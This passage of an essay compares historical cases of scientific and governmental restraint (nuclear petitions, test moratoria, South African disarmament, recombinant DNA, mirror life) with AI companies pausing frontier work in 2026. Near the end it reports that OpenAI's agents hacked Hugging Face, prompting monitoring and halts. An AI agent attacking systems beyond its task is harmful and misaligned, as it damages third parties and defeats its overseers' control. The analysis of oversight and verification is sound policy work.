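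The forum post *Remembering Joseph Rotblat* suggests writing down, when you join a project, what would make you leave. The list would at least make it harder to swap one reason for another unnoticed. But nobody else can enforce a private list, and Rotblat quit without having made one.

Szilard stayed until after the war and tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed *A Petition to the President of the United States*, which said that with Germany's defeat the danger of an atomic attack on the United States "is averted". They asked President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them, but they did not offer to stop work. Gest, a chemist who signed at another site, Oak Ridge, counts 67 signatures there in the memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic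 Bomb*.

Truman never saw the petition. Groves sent it through a chain of officials, and it reached the war secretary's office on 1 August, while the secretary and Truman were in Europe. An assistant filed it as secret. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that Groves later looked for grounds to punish Szilard, and that few signers continued in weapons work after the war, either because they could not get security clearance or because they objected to the work. An officer told Szilard that the army probably wanted to keep the text secret because readers might conclude that dissent had slowed the project.

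Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, declined to join the protest. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller, 1945), he admitted, "I worked because the problems interested me". He said he would quit if Szilard convinced him of the moral objections, but that it made little sense to protest while he kept working. This is a fair challenge to anyone who condemns a project while working on it. But the petitioners had no reason to think quitting would do more, since the army already had nearly everything it needed from them.

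### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

Four years later, scientists had a chance to stop the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to build it. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller and others wanted a crash programme to develop the "Super", as the hydrogen bomb was known. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met that October. None of the eight members present would endorse an all-out effort, although they thought it had a better than even chance of success within five years.

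Members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee disagreed in 1949 about what the United States should promise on the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop it and wrote that it "should never be produced". Fermi and Rabi wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge and to make the American commitment depend on the Soviet response. They thought existing instruments could probably detect a test by another power, so the pledge might work even without inspectors.

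The majority saw little danger in stopping work on the Super even if the Soviet Union did not do the same. They wrote that American work on the weapon would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its many atomic bombs. The committee also recommended making more atomic weapons, so the country would have given up one weapon while expanding its stock of another. An AI company that left the frontier would have nothing comparable to fall back on.

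The commissioners told Truman in a memorandum, published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not settle the question among themselves. On 31 January 1950 he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, mainly because the Soviets might succeed in building one. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a full-scale one in 1955.

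The Soviets would probably have continued even if the United States had renounced the hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet one and had been working on the problem since 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But the majority may still have been right that the country could safely hold back. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged their advice basically correct. Two weeks after its first hydrogen test, the United States showed that it had a powerful alternative by exploding an ordinary atomic bomb more than 30 times as powerful as the one it dropped on Hiroshima.

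Oppenheimer's advice counted against him. At a hearing in 1954, a government lawyer pressed him on whether he had opposed only a crash programme, and he answered that the statement he signed "opposed the program", according to TIME's *National Affairs*. The government then revoked his security clearance.

Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos during the war, opposed the hydrogen bomb before helping to design it. In 1949 he turned down Teller's invitation to work on it. Early in 1950 he and 11 other physicists publicly asked the government to promise never to use it first. After the Korean War began that June, he started to help and spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos working on the design. Fermi, who had called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing", also worked on it.

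Bethe later told an interviewer that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that he thought he might be a force for disarmament from inside. Today's AI founders give the same two reasons. The first was largely true, since Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found the workable design before Bethe fully committed. The second has some support, since in 1958 Bethe led a government panel that studied how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. But Rabi, who did not join the design effort, also urged President Eisenhower to seek a test ban, so Bethe might have had the same influence without joining.

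### Halts in testing

Governments can stop far more than a scientist can, and nuclear powers halted their test explosions several times during the Cold War. Their rivals joined some of these halts but kept testing during others.

| Halt | Response | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union alone, March 1958 | The United States and Britain went ahead with planned tests | The Soviets resumed in September 1958 |
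| All three powers, from November 1958 | Each stopped while negotiating a treaty | The Soviets resumed in September 1961, and the Americans two weeks later |
| Soviet Union alone, August 1985 | The United States kept testing | The Soviets resumed in February 1987 |
| Soviet Union alone, October 1991 | Congress imposed a halt on American tests a year later | Neither Russia nor the United States tested again for more than three decades |

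No treaty required the joint halt of 1958. The Soviets had announced their first halt just after completing a large series of tests, when they had little to lose by stopping and the Americans would have had to cancel a series they had spent months preparing. That August, with the American series nearly finished, Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviets did too. Fear of radioactive fallout had made testing unpopular around the world. Experts from both sides had also just agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect all but fairly small explosions, although nobody had built the network.

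At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to resume unless the West did. France, which had joined no agreement, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At Los Alamos, American scientists secretly ran about 35 experiments with nuclear yields so small that the government did not count them as tests. An AI developer that had promised to stop "large" training runs could similarly continue with runs it did not count as large.

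On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it exploded a bomb. By early November it had conducted more than 50 tests, including the largest explosion in history. American instruments detected the tests quickly, but the US government had missed the months of preparation. The United States could manage only small underground tests that autumn and did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. Preparing did not break the halt, which covered only explosions, but it gave the Soviets the kind of head start that a secret cheater gets in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. An AI company could likewise use a pause to gather chips and data for its next training run.

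The moratorium of 1985 was the clearest attempt to lead by example. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, stopped nuclear testing on the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, invited the United States to join him, and extended the halt several times. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviets had just finished a busy series of tests, that it could not verify a ban well enough, and that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the 18-month Soviet halt.

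Gorbachev partly answered the objection about verification. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismologists and their equipment near the main Soviet test site. The American government still did not stop testing, which suggests that its wish for new weapons mattered more than its doubts about verification. The Soviet halt did bring foreign monitors onto Soviet soil and make later agreements on verification easier.

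When Gorbachev tried halting nuclear tests again in 1991, the Soviet Union was collapsing and Americans saw much less need for new warheads. The US government followed because it no longer expected to gain much from further tests. Good monitoring helped, but it had not been enough in 1986. Similarly, rivals who could perfectly verify an AI company's exit might still carry on if they expected a large profit from their next model.

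A government also gives up less by halting nuclear tests than a company would by leaving the AI race. The Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of warheads throughout its moratorium, and they would have worked just as well when it ended, whereas an AI company's models would soon be outdated. Gorbachev also had no shareholders to satisfy, although some of his generals were unhappy with the moratorium.

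### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa went further than any of these governments and gave up a complete arsenal. It had secretly built six atomic bombs and begun a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle them soon after taking office in 1989. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the bombs hindered the country's return to normal trade and diplomacy. Some observers also suspect that the white government did not want a black-led successor to inherit them.

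South Africa therefore lost little by stopping and gained real benefits. It had no nuclear-armed rival in the region, so it did not have to worry about whether others would stop too. A leading AI company would be in nearly the opposite position, because it has rivals that might continue without it.

South Africa is more useful as an example of verification. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arrived that November, officially to check a list of nuclear materials. De Klerk did not announce until 24 March 1993 that the country had built bombs and destroyed them. The agency then added weapons specialists to its team, according to *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, the inspectors' own account (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995).

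By then the South Africans had dismantled the weapons and destroyed the bomb designs, so the inspectors worked backwards from the uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.71% uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. An enrichment plant concentrates it in a small amount of product and leaves the rest of the uranium as waste. Since the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the amounts in the product and the waste must add up to the amount that went in.

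Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, made a product with 90% uranium-235, and left waste with 0.30%. It must have made about 458 kg of product. If the government declares only 400 kg, 58 kg is missing, roughly enough for one bomb of South Africa's simple design. But if the waste really contained 0.32%, the plant made only about 436 kg. A small error in measuring the waste can therefore hide a shortfall equal to a good part of a bomb's uranium, or make one appear where none exists, so inspectors need detailed operating records to check the declaration.

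The South Africans supplied those records. Von Baeckmann and colleagues explain that the inspectors needed extensive cooperation to enter closed plants and consult old files. According to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), South Africa invited them to every site connected with the programme and filled in the shafts it had drilled for a test under their supervision. The inspectors found no sign of a remaining weapon. Heinonen (2014) writes in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that some accounting for low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs, continued after their 1993 report.

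South Africa's government had hidden its nuclear weapons programme for years, so other countries had no reason to take its word. They came to believe it because inspectors could check its account against physical evidence, and because it acted as if it wanted the inspectors to succeed. South Africa also had secret chemical and biological weapons programmes, but no international inspectors verified that those had ended.

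Inspectors could verify less at an AI company. They could compare its chips and electricity use with the work it declared, much as the IAEA compared uranium with operating records, and this might show that the company had stopped training. But it would not show that the company had given up its existing models. Copying a model doesn't leave a gap in the accounts, as hiding a bomb's worth of uranium does, so a company could delete its models in front of inspectors and still have a copy on another disk.

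## Researchers and governments that held back in biology

Biologists have halted their own work several times since the 1970s, usually before anyone had a product to sell. Governments have also halted work on biological weapons and research they funded. How closely one of these halts resembles a company's exit from the AI race depends on who stopped, what they gave up, who could verify that they had stopped, and what their rivals did.

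### A moratorium, then an industry

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and other scientists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. By the end of 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a simple way to splice genes and copy them in bacteria, which meant that many laboratories could soon run experiments like Berg's.

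In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published a letter about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They promised to put off two kinds of experiment and asked colleagues everywhere to do the same. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but historians know of none that broke the moratorium.

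The signatories led the field, so they had a lot to lose from a long halt. This one lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. Interviewed in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" and says the participants got down to guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, issued rules for the scientists it funded. A university laboratory that ignored them risked losing its grants. It would also have struggled to benefit from doing forbidden work in secret, because academics get credit by publishing.

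Companies followed almost at once. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH rules came out. In 1978 its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria, using DNA they had built chemically, which the rules restricted less than natural human genes. A competing team from Harvard had to take its experiment to a high-security military laboratory in England, where the experiment failed. Genentech listed its shares in 1980, and Boyer's were worth more than $60 million by the end of the first day. Berg co-founded a biotechnology company that year.

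Watson turned against the restrictions much sooner. Zadeh recounts in *The Doomsday Organism* that Watson warned colleagues they were postponing research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers".

None of these scientists broke a promise. They had asked for a delay until they could assess the hazards, and later experiments suggested that the hazards were small. But Boyer signed a sincere public call for restraint and founded a company in the same field 21 months later.

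### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. It gave up little, since it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons and military planners doubted that biological weapons were reliable. Officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

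The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 that banned developing or keeping biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government secretly expanded its programme after signing, using a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the true cause until 1992.

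Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States really had stopped, but it failed to convince its most important rival. It was probably still right to stop, because its safety never depended on matching Soviet weapons with biological weapons of its own.

### Two pauses in influenza research

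In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days while governments discussed rules. The discussions took longer than that, and the pause lasted a year.

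Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm, and both published them during the pause. Like the Soviet Union after its 1958 test series, they stopped when they had little to lose by doing so.

The American government imposed a second pause in October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories. It withheld money from experiments likely to make influenza viruses or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous to people. It could enforce the pause on scientists it funded but could only ask others to join. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review, under which they later allowed Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams to resume their work.

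The biosecurity expert Filippa Lentzos told Zadeh that "a whole bunch of things got published" the minute the pause ended, as if work had continued in the background. That was her impression, and some of those papers may have described older or permitted experiments. But a funder that cuts off a grant can't see everything a laboratory does with other money. Rules for this research have also taken a long time to settle. In September 2026, the Pandora Report (2026) was still covering scientists' reactions to new American guidance.

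### One scientist who went ahead

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants will inherit. CRISPR, a cheap editing tool that biologists developed in 2012, made it practical. In March 2015 Berg, David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter, and colleagues discouraged anyone from trying it in patients. That December an international summit said that proceeding would be irresponsible until the method was safe and society broadly agreed.

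*US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) describes a House spending bill that would stop the Food and Drug Administration from using its money to evaluate products that involve editing human embryos. Congress passed a version of this ban that year and has repeatedly renewed it. Since nobody can legally run a clinical trial without the agency's review, the ban keeps edited embryos out of American clinics without making the research a crime.

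In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and none had warned the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. According to Zadeh, he had expected a Nobel Prize. Other scientists' restraint may have made the experiment more attractive to him, because he could be first only if everyone else waited.

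Restraint is hard to sustain when many people can break it. If 200 laboratories could edit an embryo and each had a 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is 87%. With only five laboratories, it would be about 5%.

Berg signed another call in 2019, this time for a formal moratorium of several years. Commercial interest has grown anyway. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether it could make heritable editing safe.

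### Giving up on mirror life

The closest parallel in biology to a founder who leaves a race comes from researchers who hoped to build mirror life. Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse.

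Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, mostly recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that such a bacterium could live on nutrients that have no handedness, infect a very wide range of hosts and spread with few natural enemies. They could not rule out widespread deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought built-in safeguards would not solve the problem, because once somebody had made a safe version, others could fairly easily remove the safeguards. They expected that nobody could build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade.

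Chemists had published a short warning in 1992, but few biologists took it up. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the National Science Foundation, an American government funder. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes. Nobody at the meeting specialised in immunology or infectious disease. The foundation then awarded about $4 million to a group that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. Chinese and European funders supported similar work.

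Outsiders identified the danger of mirror life. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research that included its risks. In February 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted immunologists and ecologists with the same hope. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group, including people who wanted to build mirror cells, tried to refute the claim that such cells could be catastrophic. "We've all done our best to shoot it down," the evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper told The New York Times (2024), adding that they had failed.

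In December 2024, 38 scientists published the warning alongside a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody make mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders not fund attempts to make them. Adamala and her colleagues abandoned their own work on mirror cells, and she told the newspaper, "We're saying, 'We're not going to do it.'"

### What they gave up

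In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass write that they had started on a mirror cell around 2018 and had looked forward to seeing the field succeed. They gave up a scientific ambition, which Adamala described as making a second tree of life. The money involved was small by comparison with AI revenue, since Anthropic took in the same amount, $4 million, about every half hour in the third quarter of 2026.

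They also kept most of their other research. Biologists had once hoped that mirror cells would mass-produce mirror molecules, which can last longer as drugs because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down. Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) reports that advances in chemical synthesis have made the cells unnecessary for this. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from Glass's institute, JCVI, describes interest in the cells as purely academic. The scientists who issued the warning want no new limits on making small mirror molecules or on most synthetic-cell research. One of them, Sebastian Oehm, runs a company that develops mirror proteins.

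They had good reason to draw the line between molecules and bacteria, because bacteria, unlike molecules, can reproduce and evolve. But that line also left their careers and, in Oehm's case, a business intact, so their decision doesn't show what they would do if stopping threatened their livelihoods. Better evidence of sincerity is that most of the authors began as sceptics, and several had wanted the opposite answer.

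### The people who disagree

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has spent a decade working towards a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. It could make useful drugs, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. Adamala would draw the line at building a mirror ribosome. Zhu warns against hasty bans. He considers mirror organisms far beyond present science and sees a fundamental gap between making mirror molecules and making a living thing.

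Others doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas expects natural organisms to outcompete a mirror bacterium because they are better adapted to the available food. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biochemist David Perrin says that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026) reports that simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, suggest few existing antibiotics would work. The evidence on immune systems is less certain, and the centre is offering grants for experiments that could settle the question without building anything dangerous.

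Professionals who would carry out or regulate the research are divided too. In a survey reported in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), 27% supported prohibiting research aimed at making mirror organisms at this stage, 31% opposed a prohibition and 42% were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering the issue. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that some researchers consider calls for moratoriums premature.

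Few critics argue that anyone should build a mirror bacterium now. They mostly object to the predicted scale of the disaster, or to limits on work that comes well before building one.

### Two years of meetings and refusals

In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement at Asilomar that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The Institut Pasteur hosted a conference in Paris that June, and scientists met again in Manchester in September. Before the Manchester meeting, some wanted to abandon the goal of creating mirror life, while others thought research could safely continue under restrictions, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of Mirror Life*. At an American workshop the same month, Ellington said a mirror ribosome might be a red line, even though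 he doubts the larger danger, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Organisers planned the next major conference for Singapore in September 2026.

Private funders have acted more firmly than governments. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy published its own refusal in November 2025. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026, Ireland found no sign of a formal moratorium. The following month, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

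The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a step towards stronger government action. Proposals include a ban under the biological weapons treaty and limits on how much mirror DNA companies may make for customers. Two people who helped write the warning said in Think Global Health in 2025 that self-restraint was not enough, and noted that states such as the Soviet Union had pursued banned weapons in secret.

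Confirming that everyone has stopped is difficult. The same two authors knew of no scientist who still had the goal of creating mirror life, but *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that some laboratories have stated the goal of making a working mirror cell. Both can be true if those laboratories stated the goal before the warning or have not begun the work. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. A detector could help contain an escape, but Kalra and colleagues warn that prevention may be impossible once the first organism exists.

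They also recommend that the United States commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. Nixon took this position on biological weapons, and it makes sense here for a similar reason. A country gains nothing from having its own mirror bacterium if a rival's escapes.

### What makes restraint easier

The conditions that helped biologists hold back are mostly missing from frontier AI.

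| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products are far away | Partly: the first big company was two years off | Yes: at least a decade, with few foreseeable uses | No: Anthropic had $16.8 billion in revenue in one quarter |
| Few groups can do the work | At first, but the method spread quickly | Yes | Yes |
| Public or charitable funders pay | Yes | Yes | No: investors and customers do |
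| Outsiders can see the work | Mostly, through publication | Mostly, through publication | Partly: data centres are visible, but unreleased models are not |
| Researchers agree about the danger | Enough for a short pause | Widely among those who had the goal, less so elsewhere | Many leaders fear catastrophe but disagree about its likelihood and about stopping |

Distance from a product matters most, because it also makes the other conditions easier to meet. People don't need to agree closely about a danger if they would lose little by avoiding it. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm. A scientist who valued a mirror bacterium at $100 million should refuse to build it if the chance of catastrophe were above one in a million. A company that expected AI to bring $10 trillion in benefits should refuse to build it only if the chance were above 10%. If one person put the risk at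 0.1% and another at 50%, both would give up the bacterium, but only the second would give up the AI.

Mirror biology offers some support for this. Scientists have mostly agreed not to make mirror bacteria, which have little use. They still argue about mirror ribosomes, which might make valuable drugs and which an established laboratory has spent years trying to build.

Oehm told BBC Science Focus that the debate is easier than with other technologies because mirror molecules are useful and fairly safe, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful. AI developers can't separate the useful from the dangerous as easily, because the abilities that let a model do valuable work on software and research also let it attack computer systems or help build its successor.

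Frontier AI has few capable groups, which should make an agreement easier to negotiate. But the small number helps less than in the earlier calculation, because each company is far more than 1% likely to continue. Mirror life was "a minor subfield" and lightly funded, according to the forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world*, and many of the people working towards it signed the warning. If one frontier AI company left, its rivals would have the money and staff to take over much of its work.

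Lentzos calls funders and academic publishers "the real levers of scientific careers". A biologist who defied them would lose grants and recognition. AI companies, by contrast, keep much of their best work unpublished, and the investors and chip suppliers, who could cut them off, profit when they continue. A government could take over the funders' role by licensing large training runs, though its own interest in military power might make it reluctant to restrict them.

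The biologists' way of raising the alarm would be easier to copy. They asked specialists from other fields to refute their fear, published the technical case at length, and briefed several governments in advance to avoid surprising them. Glass told Ornes that they also reached the Chinese government indirectly. An AI company with a frightening test result could likewise ask outside scientists, including some who doubt the danger, to look for mistakes in it before the company announces that it is stopping.

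## Delays, holds and calls for a joint slowdown

Biologists mostly halted work that nobody was selling yet, whereas AI companies have stopped parts of their work while customers were waiting. These partial stops never lasted long, but they are the best evidence of how a founder would handle a complete one. Observers can learn more from a stop that is expensive, visible and impossible for the company to undo quietly. A stop also does more good if rivals respond.

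### Two early holds

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs. It released only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. The full model came out that November. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy. OpenAI had no product to sell, so it lost little by waiting, and the delay kept the technology from other people for about six months.

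In 2022 Anthropic made a much larger sacrifice by holding back its first Claude chatbot. It finished training the model that summer and kept it private, partly to test it further and partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November set off a race anyway. Claude did not reach the public until March 2023, so Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the product that created the mass market. Hardly anyone noticed the hold, so competitors had little chance to respond to it.

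### The calls of 2026

At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei favoured a pause, provided every competitor joined. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that on 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on its progress towards recursive self-improvement. The company wanted the world to have the option of a joint, verifiable pause. Clark told CNN that in the car he was driving, "all I have is a gas pedal". Quartz (2026) reported that Claude was by then contributing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier.

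Eight days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, a form of government restraint that Clark had not mentioned. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them. The order limited who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

The staff petition followed on 28 July, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Its signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The petition did not commit any company to using them. Of the first 1,134 signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, so most signers were agreeing with their bosses. Still, almost a quarter signed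 anonymously, which suggests some thought signing could hurt them.

Amodei went further on 12 September. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Two things changed his mind: the attack on Hugging Face, and the faster progress since about the summer as AI helped to build its successors. His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to only one of them:

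| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic promised to do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company | Accept them at once |
| Common safety standards, and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democracies, with help from governments | Nothing |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and other democracies | Nothing |

The essay mainly demanded slower progress, but Anthropic agreed only to let outsiders watch it and made no promise about its own speed.

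Berkowitz quotes the other leaders' replies from the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis was the most careful, saying that the direction was correct but the details needed work. In their replies, none of the three named a training run he would delay.

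Amodei and Musk each had reasons besides fear to support a slowdown. Karpf objected that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion while it prepared to sell shares. A slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, only the leader can make the industry safer by slowing down, so Anthropic's lead makes Amodei's restraint useful even though it also makes his motives suspect. Musk's company trailed, so it stood to gain ground if the leaders slowed.

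David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. The companies kept asking for limits after the November midterms, which makes the stunt explanation less likely. To answer the charge of regulatory capture, they had to accept burdens that their competitors did not share.

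### What competitors may agree to

Even companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products could be one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled that year. A safety motive may not be a defense. In 1978 an engineering society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, but the Supreme Court held that nobody may defend such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies would have to make a similar argument.

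An antitrust suit followed on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. A plaintiff in this kind of case normally has to prove an agreement, and four executives praising the same essay in public is weak evidence of one. Public statements can still lead to antitrust charges. In 2006 Valassis, a company that printed newspaper coupons, settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had used a call with stock analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war.

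The law lets competitors jointly ask the government for rules that would limit competition, which partly explains why the petition and the essays address Washington. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. But the law also lets any company slow down alone, which is what Sacks had asked for, so the legal limits on coordination don't excuse a company from doing that.

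### What the companies actually stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed some frontier work between July and November:

| Step | Cost | What outsiders could check | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halts after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks of late-stage training on its newest models, and longer for its largest run | Only what OpenAI reported | OpenAI's own judgment |
| OpenAI's September halt | 11 days of training its most advanced models | Only what OpenAI reported | OpenAI's own judgment |
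| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | At least six weeks for one model | Evaluators inside the company could confirm it | Anthropic's own judgment, in January at the earliest |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days for each such model | Evaluators could confirm the dates | Anthropic can drop it at any time, since it is an experiment |

All four steps are reversible, and no outsider has to agree before the company resumes. They differ more in why the company stopped.

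### OpenAI's halts

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted that work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was time to build tools to coordinate such pacing across labs and countries.

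A company whose agents have just hacked another company has to repair its security, whatever its leaders think about human extinction. Sincere and insincere founders would both have accepted this halt, so it is weak evidence of whether Altman would stop if nothing had gone wrong.

OpenAI's continuing monitoring costs are somewhat better evidence than a two-week pause. It estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company that spent $10 billion a year running models would pay another $2 billion a year to monitor them, whereas a two-week pause takes up less than 4% of one year. But OpenAI also wants to avoid another embarrassing attack, so even this expense doesn't prove that it would put safety before its position in the race.

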